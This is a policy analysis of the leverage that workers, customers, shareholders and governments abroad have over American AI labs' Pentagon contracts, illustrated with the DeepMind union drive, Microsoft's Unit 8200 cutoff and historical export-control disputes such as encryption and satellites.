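Someone who dislikes OpenAI's work for the Pentagon may also dislike Mistral's work for the French army or Helsing's drones. The European suppliers entered defense willingly, and their terms are not obviously stricter. When the French ministry announced its agreement with Mistral, it named no limits on surveillance or weapons. Open weights carry even fewer conditions. Mistral published Large 3 under a license that lets anyone use it for any purpose, so US Central Command could run it without Mistral's permission. Switching to Chinese models would not avoid military ties either, since Reuters has reported that Chinese military procurement notices mention DeepSeek.

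European limits on military and surveillance uses of AI mostly come from the state. French policy rules out lethal weapons that choose and attack targets with no human control. This is firmer than the American directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", though a French minister could rewrite the policy, just as American officials could rewrite the directive. On surveillance, France treats foreigners much as the United States does. A 2015 law lets its intelligence services intercept communications abroad under looser rules than those that protect people in France. Germany is stricter, because its Constitutional Court held in 2020 that the constitution protects foreigners abroad from German surveillance, and parliament had to rewrite the law governing the foreign intelligence service. German law would protect a Spaniard from being profiled by a machine better than OpenAI's contract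 would, but that protection comes from a German court and would apply equally if the German service used an American model.

The stronger reply to the objection is that building models at home gives citizens a say in how their military uses them. A French citizen who thinks the army is misusing Mistral can write to a deputy, join a party or take the state to court, but has no such means against the Pentagon. This doesn't help people in Mali or Iran, who have no more say over the French army's models than over the American army's.

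## Workers, customers and shareholders abroad

Europeans who object to how US Central Command uses an American AI model cannot vote in US elections, and no European government is known to have pressed the labs on their behalf. They may still have private ties to the companies, since some people abroad build the labs' models, many more pay to use them, and millions own a small part of Google or Microsoft through a pension.

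Some argue that workers, customers and shareholders abroad can act where governments hesitate. Washington can answer a European law with tariffs, but it has no obvious way to punish a researcher in London who resigns or a customer in Oslo who cancels a subscription. The researcher can find another job and the customer another chatbot, so neither loses much by leaving, and a lab should believe their threats to do so. Staff in London also contribute to the military product, because they improve Gemini, which Google adapts for the Pentagon.

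But Google would expect the same penalty from Washington for leaving defense work no matter who asked it to leave. To succeed, workers, customers and shareholders abroad therefore have to apply very strong pressure or ask for something that Washington doesn't mind losing.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

In 2018, Google staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google gave up the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the promise from its website in February 2025. In April 2026, more than 600 employees urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, not to let the Pentagon use Google's AI for classified work, but Google signed an agreement allowing it.

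On May 5 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognize them as representatives of DeepMind's London staff. They wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the 2018 promise, set up an independent ethics body and let employees refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Staff were also considering "research strikes", in which they would hold back work likely to improve products such as Gemini.

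The union announced that 98 percent had voted in favor, but Nolan (2026) noted in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that only CWU members at DeepMind took part. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the rest of the roughly 1,000 people covered by the bid wanted.

Google refused to recognise the unions two weeks later. A spokesperson said it had declined "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026), but it offered to meet the unions through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The offer opened a 20-working-day period for talks, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal, to impose recognition (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition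 but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026).

The unions still had no recognition at the start of December. London staff, by then put at 1,200, were due to vote soon (Steinhorn 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*). Management had first told staff that unions were undemocratic, employees said, and later argued that a union could bargain only over pay and hours. In November Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

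Staff have won one clear concession, on their right to criticize Google after leaving. Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer who worked on power grids, stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement and formally resigned on October 20. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) gives her reasons. She then spoke openly, although her contract forbade her from ever disparaging Google. In early November an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce that clause against people who criticize it after leaving, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Google gave up little by making this change, and the Pentagon had no reason to object to it. Italy's privacy regulator won its concessions from OpenAI under similar conditions.

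Organizers think they can win more because DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace. Liguori told Steinhorn that models such as Gemini need continuous maintenance, so a lab could not withstand a strike, though she added that nobody was close to one. But current and former Google employees told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had left them with less bargaining power than in 2018. Some organizers want to unionize before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable.

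Even the 2018 victory had limited effect. Google left Maven, but the Pentagon continued the program with other suppliers, and Computer Weekly cites reports that the American military has used it for targeting in the Iran war.

### What British law makes an employer discuss

The coming vote will decide less about military contracts than its organizers hope. Under *Schedule A1* to Britain's main trade union law, a union that wins compulsory recognition can make the employer negotiate over "pay, hours and holidays". The employer can agree to discuss other matters but doesn't have to. Even on pay, Google must negotiate but can refuse the union's demands.

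Winning recognition has become easier. For applications made since October 30, 2026, a union needs only a majority of those who vote in a ballot, according to the official guidance, *Statutory Recognition*. If 400 of the 1,200 staff voted, 201 yes votes would be enough. Until the Employment Rights Act 2025 changed the rule, at least 40 percent of the whole group also had to vote yes, which would have meant 480 people. A union that loses a ballot can't apply again for the same staff for three years, so organizers have reason to choose their timing carefully.

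A union might still bring part of the dispute into negotiations as a question of pay. In 2017 the Court of Appeal ruled for airline pilots whose employer had read the three subjects narrowly. According to Old Square Chambers' *Judgment handed down in BALPA v Jet2.com Ltd by Court of Appeal* (2017), the duty to negotiate covers any proposal that "relates to" those subjects, even one that would give individual pilots no enforceable right. On that reasoning, DeepMind staff could probably insist on discussing a rule that nobody loses pay or a bonus for declining a military project, but they could not insist on discussing whether Google sells Gemini to the Pentagon, because the sale has no direct connection with anyone's wages.

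The law on strikes is wider. It protects a British union from an employer's lawsuit over a strike if the union is pursuing a "trade dispute". *Meaning of "trade dispute" in Part V* of the same law requires such a dispute to relate wholly or mainly to matters such as terms of employment or the allocation of work, so a strike to make Google drop a customer would probably not qualify.

*British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn* (1977) suggests how a union could bring its objection within the law. BBC technicians threatened to block the satellite broadcast of the English soccer cup final because viewers in apartheid South Africa would be able to watch it. The Court of Appeal sided with the BBC because the technicians' quarrel was with apartheid, not their employment. But Lord Denning added that the union could have asked for a contract clause excusing its members from such broadcasts, and that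 if the BBC had refused, there "might be a trade dispute".

DeepMind's staff have already asked for a clause giving them the right to refuse work on moral grounds. Of their demands, this is the one they could most safely strike over, but it would also trouble the Pentagon least, because an engineer who used the right would keep her job while a colleague did the work, perhaps in another of DeepMind's dozen or so offices in North America and Europe. The clause would constrain Google only if so many specialists used it that the company could not staff a project.

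### How Microsoft cut off part of Israel's Unit 8200

Pressure on Microsoft over Israel got further, because the company restricted a military customer's use of its services. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the NSA, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Sources inside the unit said officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets in Gaza. Most of the material was in a data center in the Netherlands, and some was in Ireland.

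In May Microsoft had said that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines. The journalists supplied information that the company did not have or had not looked for. Within ten days Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

Current and former Microsoft employees were pressing the company at the same time. Their group, No Azure for Apartheid, camped at its headquarters near Seattle, where police arrested 18 people on August 20. Days later protesters occupied the office of Brad Smith, the company's president, and Microsoft fired several employees. Most of these protesters were in the United States, so foreigners deserve only part of the credit. But reporters abroad supplied the evidence, and the location of the data gave European regulators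 a reason to take an interest.

On September 25 Smith told staff that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry. Investigators had compared the reporting with Microsoft's own business records, without reading the customer's files, and confirmed parts of it, including the storage in the Netherlands. Smith wrote that Microsoft does not supply technology for mass surveillance of civilians and had applied that rule in every country.

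According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved up to 8,000 terabytes of recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft stopped supplying the surveillance, but that may therefore not have ended it.

In December the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate. It alleged that Microsoft had processed Palestinians' data unlawfully in Europe and had made the breach harder to examine by letting the unit remove the recordings so quickly. The regulator said it was assessing the complaint. A finding against Microsoft could bring a fine and would warn other cloud companies about storing a foreign army's intercepts in the EU, though they would probably respond by storing them elsewhere.

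### Why an ally's army is easier to refuse than the Pentagon

Microsoft gave up little by its decision. It lost what one unit was paying but kept the rest of its business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity work. Israel could not bar Microsoft from American contracts or stop it from selling abroad, and Washington took no known action on Israel's behalf. V and W in the inequality were both small, so a modest risk to the company's reputation and staff relations was enough to prompt the decision.

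Microsoft has treated its own government differently. In 2019, when employees asked it to cancel a US Army contract for augmented-reality headsets, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected. That principle would also cover Israel's elected government. Smith could answer that he had objected to one use, the mass surveillance of civilians, and had not refused the customer. If so, the same rule should apply to American surveillance of foreigners. Outsiders do not know whether the agreement that Microsoft signed in May 2026 for the Pentagon's classified networks includes that rule.

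A contract can also make it harder for a company to refuse an allied government. Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud deal with Israel, in 2021. According to Breese, the deal bars both companies from shutting off their services or denying them to a particular government body. DeepMind's staff want Google to do to Israel what Microsoft did, but Google would probably have to break that contract.

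### Cancelled subscriptions

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon late on February 27, 2026, hours after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The next day, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to Sensor Tower. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. It also reached first place in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Luxembourg, Norway and Switzerland, according to the analytics firm Appfigures.

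Those rankings are the best evidence of a reaction by country, but they show only which app people downloaded most over a few days, not how many stopped paying OpenAI. QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel, said within days that 1.5 million people had joined. That count included pledges and shared posts as well as cancellations, and the campaign's supporters were mainly in the United States.

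By a rough calculation, a boycott would need about 417,000 lasting cancellations for OpenAI's lost revenue to match the most its Pentagon contract was worth, $100 million a year. This assumes a standard ChatGPT subscription of $20 a month, or $240 a year. OpenAI has about 45 million paying users, so fewer than one in a hundred would have to leave. If dropping the contract also brought a mild penalty from Washington of $300 million a year, the number would rise to about 1.7 million, or one subscriber in 27. If the penalty were the $2 billion that Anthropic described in court, it would be 8.8 million, nearly a fifth of all subscribers.

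| Expected penalty from Washington | Lasting cancellations needed | Share of paying users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 417,000 | 0.9 percent |
| $300 million a year | 1.7 million | 3.7 percent |
| $2 billion a year | 8.8 million | 19 percent |

These figures favor the boycotters because they assume that everyone who left would return if OpenAI gave up the work. But they leave out free users, whose departure would reduce OpenAI's advertising revenue and influence. The middle figure still isn't absurd for a worldwide campaign, and people abroad could account for a good part of it.

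OpenAI changed the agreement within three days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The company added the surveillance promise for Americans and the exclusion of the NSA. Lawyers, OpenAI's own employees and rival labs' staff were also criticizing the deal, so the cancellations explain only part of the change.

Only the NSA's exclusion helps customers in Berlin or Oslo, and those who switched to Claude in protest chose a company whose own limit also covered only domestic surveillance. An organizer abroad who wanted more would have to demand terms that cover foreigners and ask people to boycott OpenAI until it accepts them. The February campaign set no such terms.

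### What people abroad tell pollsters

Majorities in most countries surveyed opposed using weapons that choose their own targets. In late 2020, the polling company Ipsos polled about 19,000 adults in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It explained that such weapons, unlike drones, select and attack targets "without human intervention", and asked how people felt about using them in war. Sixty-one percent were opposed and 21 percent in favor. Opposition reached about three-quarters in Sweden, but more than half of Indian respondents were in favor.

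An advocacy group paid for the poll, which described a machine acting entirely alone. Answers can change with the context. In a 2016 experiment with American respondents, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support for such weapons rose when people thought other countries were developing them. Europeans who have since watched Russia's drone war in Ukraine might answer differently now.

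In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans and about 28,000 adults in 24 other countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. The median share across countries who trusted the United States was 37 percent, compared with 53 percent for the EU and 27 percent for China. The question covered AI in general, so a person could distrust American regulation because of deepfakes or job losses and have no view on its military use.

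Both polls predate the labs' Pentagon contracts, and neither asked whether people would act on their opinions. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons may keep paying for ChatGPT, particularly after hearing that OpenAI's contract restricts them. A few weeks of cancellation figures are more useful to a lab estimating p than either survey.

### Norway's fund and the big technology companies

Foreign shareholders act on a larger scale than subscribers. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil money, is worth about $2 trillion and owns on average about 1.5 percent of every listed company in the world. Norway's central bank manages the fund under ethical guidelines that parliament has endorsed. An independent Council on Ethics investigates companies and recommends which to exclude, and the bank's board decides. The board can exclude a company for its products, such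 as tobacco or nuclear weapons, or for its conduct, for instance when there is an unacceptable risk that it contributes to serious violations of rights in war.

In August 2025 Norway's sovereign wealth fund excluded five Israeli banks, as well as the American company Caterpillar because Israeli forces were using its bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property. The State Department said it was "very troubled", and Senator Lindsey Graham suggested tariffs on Norway and visa restrictions for the people who run the fund.

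On November 4, Norway's parliament suspended further ethical exclusions. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, argued that the guidelines might soon force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, because of their work for Israel. The fund, which pays for about a quarter of Norway's government budget, would then no longer track the world market. The government asked a committee to propose new guidelines by October 2026, and parliament must consider any change.

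The suspension counts against the view that ethical investors are a source of leverage. The politicians responsible for the fund stopped the rules when they were close to being applied to American companies over military work. Norwegians would have borne the cost, giving up part of their best-performing investments and perhaps risking American retaliation. A lab that had feared exclusion would have sharply lowered its estimate of p.

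Exclusion would also have done little direct harm. When the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand sold its Palantir shares in October 2024 over the company's work for Israel, it found buyers easily, and Palantir's share price roughly quadrupled over the following year. A seller also loses its votes. The suspension left Norway's central bank free to vote, and in December 2025 it used the fund's stake in Microsoft, about 1.35 percent and worth some $50 billion, to back a proposal that the company report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems. Microsoft's management opposed the proposal, and shareholders rejected it.

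### The votes that shareholders have

Microsoft gives each share one vote, so a foreign fund can hope to persuade other shareholders. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares with ten votes each and control a little over half of all votes, so they could defeat a resolution against the Pentagon agreement even if every other shareholder supported it. Such resolutions are normally only advice to the board anyway.

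Outside shareholders have even less influence over who runs Anthropic. Under an arrangement the company published in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that gives it, in stages, the power to elect most of the board. Shareholders with voting rights elect the rest, but large investors such as Google bought stakes without those rights. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but foreign investors would need Anthropic's founders, employees and American backers to join them.

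The trust might protect the limits Anthropic set on military use, since the trustees gain nothing from a higher share price. It is less likely to push the company out of defense work. In 2025 the trust appointed a new trustee, Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defense think tank.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance profit against a stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. If such a company is listed, investors who together own at least $2 million of its shares can sue its directors for failing to balance the two. A foreign pension fund could easily meet that threshold and argue that "humanity" includes people outside the United States. It would probably lose, because Delaware courts accept almost any balance struck by informed directors with no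 personal interest in the decision, and Anthropic's directors could reply that defending democracies is part of the company's purpose.

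## Past cases in which foreign buyers could go elsewhere

No foreign pension fund has sued Anthropic's directors, and no government has threatened a lab's sales over its Pentagon contract. But foreigners have clashed with Washington over American technology many times since the 1960s. In the five disputes described here, they had some alternative to buying American or tried to build one. American companies were usually losing sales and lobbied Washington for much the same changes, so judging how much credit the foreigners deserve takes some care.

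### France and the large computers

In the mid-1960s France was developing a hydrogen bomb outside NATO's control. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) restated the American policy of opposing any new nuclear force that was not assigned to the alliance. The policy covered large computers because weapons designers use them to simulate explosions.

In late 1964, Dean Rusk weighed two computer sales to France in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*. He mostly considered whether a refusal would slow the French program enough to justify interfering with trade. In the same letter, he favored selling France 63 kilograms of uranium-235 because a 1959 agreement between the two governments covered it, while no agreement covered the computers.

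France's atomic energy authority, the CEA, wanted the new machines that Control Data and IBM announced in 1964. The US government refused an export license in May 1965, according to Mounier-Kuhn's *Les supercalculateurs* (2013), though other histories date the refusal to 1966. In July 1966 President de Gaulle approved the Plan Calcul, a program to build a French computer industry, and in December the state set up a company, CII.

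The plan never produced a substitute for the machines Washington had withheld. CII started out making computers under license from an American firm, Scientific Data Systems. Mounier-Kuhn rates its later Iris 80 as roughly equal to a mid-range IBM. The French government spent more than $100 million in the first five years. *Plan Calcul* (2022) shows from the program's archives that the government had wanted an ordinary commercial industry but ended up as CII's funder, entrepreneur and customer.

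Even French state bodies avoided CII when they could. According to Mounier-Kuhn's *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions*, senior air defense officers were allowed to keep IBM after arguing that changing computers would endanger national security, while civilian air traffic control had to switch. The CEA insisted on the most powerful machines, whoever made them. So the users closest to defense were among the least willing to do without American suppliers.

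Washington partly gave way within 17 months. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US Treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, agreed that the CEA's civilian side could buy large American computers but its weapons division could not. The civilian side got a Control Data 6600 a year later and a large IBM computer in 1968. American companies' interest in the French market is a likelier reason for the compromise than competition from CII, which did not yet exist. By 1969 France had 148 large computers, more than any country except the United States.

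France tested the bomb in August 1968 despite the refusal. Billaud, who worked on the project, blamed earlier delays on a lack of official support before 1966 and said a tip from a foreign source had sped up the final stage.

The ban on the weapons division lasted at least another eight years. In 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the French he would consider a request sympathetically, and they ordered a Control Data 7600 for weapons design. IBM found out and objected, because officials had consistently told it that such sales were forbidden. In the 1975 *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt advised Kissinger to let France buy one large computer from whichever American company it liked, partly to avoid IBM's criticism. They also doubted that a single computer gave Washington enough leverage to change French policy on nuclear exports.

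By May 1976 Kissinger wanted President Ford to approve the computer sale to France. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he reasoned that a refusal would offend the French and endanger their growing military cooperation with the United States. A refusal would also do no more than slow their weapons work, since they could try combining several less advanced American computers they already owned. Ford did not mark a decision on the memorandum. IBM's complaint affected which companies could compete for the order more than whether France should get a computer. French industry played little part, since Honeywell-Bull, which had an American parent, absorbed CII that same year.

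### A French order to an American subsidiary

The Soviet Union planned a 3,000-mile pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The Reagan administration feared that it would make NATO allies dependent on Moscow and earn the Soviets money to buy Western technology. Europeans wanted the work as much as the gas. Pipeline equipment orders might total $10 billion to $15 billion in the first half of the 1980s, according to *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a brief for Congress (Hardt and Gold 1982).

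After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. That stopped General Electric from exporting the rotors for the pipeline's compressors. But a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, held a license to make the same rotors, so in June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American designs. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the legal basis was a clause, standard in American licenses since the early 1950s, in which the buyer promises to follow American rules on resale.

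The French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, had compressors ready to ship, and President Mitterrand's government ordered it to deliver them. Two leading French opposition groups said the order might be illegal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties* (1982). Dresser, caught between the French and American governments, sued the Commerce Department on August 23 to head off the American penalties, as Judge Joyce Hens Green noted in her order.

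Three days later a freighter left Le Havre with three compressors on board. The US government immediately banned exports of American goods and technology to Dresser's subsidiary and to Creusot-Loire, a main contractor for the pipeline (*Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*, a New Zealand press report on Papers Past). Even then, an American head office could cut off its own staff abroad, and Dresser's French engineers lost access to the parent company's design database in Pittsburgh.

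Britain, West Germany and Italy told their companies to deliver as well. "We want to deliver, we shall deliver," said British prime minister Margaret Thatcher, whose government ordered the Scottish firm John Brown to ship the first six of 21 turbines. John Brown went ahead although it had American subsidiaries that Washington could punish. In *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the administration's firmness and stressed how vulnerable the Soviet economy was to Western sanctions. By October the penalties on the European companies covered only oil and gas equipment.

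American businesses were lobbying against the controls at the same time. Leaders of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that the controls would damage the country's reputation as a reliable supplier and might be illegal. American firms had already lost pipeline orders to competitors, and Japan's Komatsu had contracts to supply 900 pipelaying machines. In September, opponents in the House of Representatives narrowly failed to overturn the controls.

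Reagan lifted the embargo on November 13, 1982, less than five months after extending it. He said that an agreement with the allies on trade with the Soviet Union had made it unnecessary, according to the Reagan Library (1982). France denied being part of any such agreement. The Press's *France remains apart from gasline accord* (1982) reported that Mitterrand had refused from the start to trade anything for the end of the embargo.

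Foreign governments deserve most of the credit here. The lobbyists had lost their vote in Congress six weeks earlier, and the equipment was leaving European ports anyway. Events in Poland may also have influenced Reagan. The authorities there released the trade union leader Lech Wałęsa that same weekend, though they had not yet ended martial law.

The French order also let Dresser tell Washington that French law had left its subsidiary no choice, but Washington still imposed the penalty. A lab that obeyed a European law against the Pentagon's wishes could make the same argument, and it would carry as little weight under Trump's June 2026 memorandum.

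### Keys in escrow

For most of the 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed the government's permission to export it. The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key, a secret number that unlocks the message. From 1992 companies could easily export software with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possible keys, while people in the United States could use 128-bit keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore produced a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

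In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each keep half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. Use of the chip was voluntary, but officials hoped that government orders and easier export would make it the standard. Foreign companies had little reason to buy a telephone whose key the US government held, and few Americans wanted one either. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the part of the system that gave investigators access.

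Foreigners soon showed how weak the export version was. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at INRIA in France, broke a 40-bit Netscape message in eight days, mostly with idle workstations. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many combinations, and the same machines would have needed about 1,400 years to try them all. In 1998 a purpose-built American machine broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

Foreign programmers also supplied strong encryption that American companies could not export. In Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson wrote a free implementation of Netscape's security protocol with full-length keys. Brokat, a German firm, sold banks software that gave strong encryption to customers whose American browsers had only weak encryption. In 1999 RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, opened a subsidiary in Australia and hired Young and Hudson to write products there,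 beyond the reach of American export law. That June, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

Meanwhile, the administration kept looking for a compromise, and in late 1996 it let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build in a way for the government to recover keys. Lotus, then part of IBM, had already made its own deal for the export version of its office software, Notes. The keys were 64 bits long, but the program attached 24 of those bits in a form only the NSA could read, so the agency had only 40 left to break. A Swedish newspaper reported in 1997 that Sweden's parliament and tax authority were using the program, and that some officials there had not known about the arrangement.

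Allied governments would not adopt the common system Washington wanted. In March 1997 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted guidelines that let each member set its own policy on access to keys. In December 1998 the United States persuaded 32 other countries to control mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits. But each country could decide how strictly to apply the controls, and six months later Germany announced that it would leave encryption unrestricted.

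In January 2000, almost seven years after the Clipper announcement, the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption with keys of any length to nearly every country after one technical review. Domestic pressure explains much of the change. By 1999 a majority of the House had sponsored a bill to free exports, and that May a federal appeals court found that the controls on publishing source code violated the First Amendment. Industry groups, which had an interest in a high estimate, had warned of losses of up to $60 billion. Vice President Al Gore was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

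Then, in July 2000, the administration freed most encryption exports to the EU and eight other countries, in response to the EU opening its own encryption trade with almost the same group weeks earlier. The American companies' main argument in Washington, that the controls only handed sales to foreigners, would have convinced few people if there had been no foreign products.

### Satellites without American parts

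In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed soon after launch. Engineers from Loral, which made the satellite, helped review the accident, and investigators later concluded that Loral and another company, Hughes, had passed on knowledge that could improve Chinese missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites and their parts onto the US Munitions List, the State Department's register of military goods, effective March 1999. Loral settled the government's charges for $14 million in 2002.

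The change affected allies more than was needed to address the Chinese launches. An American company now needed a State Department license even to discuss technical details with a customer in Canada or France. The rules also covered American parts in foreign satellites, so the owner of a European satellite with one listed American component needed Washington's permission to ship it to a launch site in China.

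The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, started offering satellites with no parts on the list. Chinese rockets launched at least six of them between 2005 and 2012, for customers including Eutelsat, a large European operator, and Indonesia's Indosat.

American manufacturers lost much of the market over the same period, though estimates of the loss vary. By one widely quoted count, their share fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. Another puts it at an average of 83 percent before 1999 and about 50 percent afterward. In a Commerce Department survey, companies blamed the rules for roughly $2.4 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006.

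Other causes probably contributed. American firms had built two large constellations of telephone satellites, Iridium and Globalstar, in the late 1990s, which made their earlier share look unusually high. The telecom crash then cut orders. Operators bought only about 20 large commercial satellites a year, so a single order could shift a country's share by five points. At that rate, six satellites launched in China over eight years come to about 4 percent of the market, far too few to explain a fall of 30 points or more. If the export rules caused most of the fall, they did so by making ordinary customers in allied countries tired of American paperwork.

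The alternative also turned out to contain American parts. In 2013 Aeroflex, an American electronics company, agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges that included selling parts without the required licenses. Some of those parts had ended up in the supposedly American-free satellites. Thales Alenia Space gave up the product line.

Washington took more than 15 years to relax the rules. In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most communications satellites could leave the Munitions List without harm to security. In January 2013 Congress gave the president back the power to move them, and the Commerce Department took over regulating them in November 2014. American satellite makers had lobbied for this throughout, and the Pentagon worried that a shrinking industry would serve it badly. Foreign competition was the best evidence for both. The change did not help customers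 who had bought French satellites in order to launch from China, because the ban on Chinese launches stayed.

### After the Snowden disclosures

Documents that Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013 showed that the NSA was still trying to get around encryption after its earlier defeat on the issue. It was spending about $250 million a year on a program that included secretly influencing the design of commercial products. It was also tapping, overseas, the private cables that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their own data centers.

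After Snowden's disclosures, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, expected American cloud providers to lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. An analyst at the research firm Forrester thought the figure could reach $180 billion. But Amazon's worldwide cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $7.9 billion in 2015. It might have grown faster without the disclosures, but most foreign customers had not left.

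Some foreign buyers left American suppliers after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance. Cisco, which makes network equipment, reported in November 2013 that quarterly orders had fallen 18 percent in China, 25 percent in Brazil and 30 percent in Russia. Its executives blamed the disclosures for some of the Chinese decline, though business in emerging markets was slowing generally. In June 2014 the German interior ministry announced that it would end Verizon's contract for government communications and give the work to Deutsche Telekom. Germany could switch easily because a domestic company was ready to take over.

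In a much larger purchase, Brazil chose 36 Gripen jets from Sweden's Saab over Boeing's F/A-18 in December 2013, for about $4.5 billion. President Dilma Rousseff had called off a state visit to Washington that September after learning that the NSA had intercepted her communications. "The NSA problem ruined it for the Americans," a Brazilian official told Reuters. Officially, Brazil chose the Gripen for its price and Saab's willingness to share technology. Those reasons are plausible, since the Gripen was the cheapest of the three finalists. France's Rafale also lost, even though France had not been accused of spying on Rousseff. Brazil also remained dependent on Washington, because the new Gripen uses a General Electric engine.

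American companies changed their products faster than the US government changed its rules. Within about six months, Google and Yahoo had encrypted the traffic between their data centers, and Microsoft had promised to do the same. In 2014, Apple set up iPhones so that it could not unlock them for the police. WhatsApp, which has most of its users outside the United States, finished encrypting all messages from sender to recipient in April 2016. After photographs showed NSA staff opening Cisco's parcels to plant bugs, the company shipped some customers' equipment to decoy addresses.

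Foreign customers were one reason for these changes. The companies' engineers were also furious about the taps, and many American users objected to surveillance. The companies could make the changes because encrypting their own cables was legal and cheap, and the US government had no contract it could cancel in response. The FBI complained, and in 2016 the Justice Department went to court to make Apple help unlock a dead gunman's phone, but it dropped the case when it found another way in. The encryption made secret tapping harder, but orders under Section 702 still required the companies to hand over foreigners' messages.

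Customers were less interested when protection cost money. In 2015 Microsoft announced a German cloud service whose data only a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary could open, so that an American court order to Microsoft would not be enough to obtain the data. The service cost more than Microsoft's ordinary one and had fewer features. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it in 2018.

### Who moved Washington

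The four questions from the start of this reference need one adjustment here. In these disputes, the potential replacement for an American company was usually a foreign supplier, so substitution helped the foreign side. With the labs, the Pentagon is the one that can switch suppliers.

| Case | What foreigners could take away | Could the company separate the disputed part? | Could someone else supply it? | Washington's penalty for siding with foreigners | Result and time |
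|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French computers | Orders, military cooperation | Yes, by civilian and weapons users | Not for the largest machines | Refused export license | Civilian sales after 17 months; weapons sale recommended after 11 years |
| Siberian pipeline | Control of factories on their soil | No | Mostly, through European license holders | Export ban on companies that delivered | Controls lifted in under 5 months |
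| Encryption | Software and telephone orders | Yes, with weaker export versions | Yes, increasingly from 1995 | Prosecution for unlicensed export | Most limits gone after almost 7 years |
| Satellites | Satellite orders | No, since rules followed each part | Yes, European makers | Fines | Relaxed after more than 15 years |
| Snowden disclosures | Cloud, network and arms contracts | Partly, with local data centers | For networks and jets; rarely for cloud | None for encrypting | Company changes within 6 months to 3 years |

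The pipeline and satellite disputes suggest that a business lobby is more effective when foreign governments back it. American companies lobbied in both disputes, and both times they could show that foreign competitors were taking their orders. Over the pipeline, four allied governments defied Washington publicly and together, and Reagan gave in within months. Over the satellites, individual operators quietly bought from French suppliers, as Hirschman would have predicted of customers who had an alternative, and no allied government made it a major quarrel. The legal form of the controls also mattered, because Reagan could end the pipeline controls with one order, while the satellite rule was written into law and only Congress could lift it.

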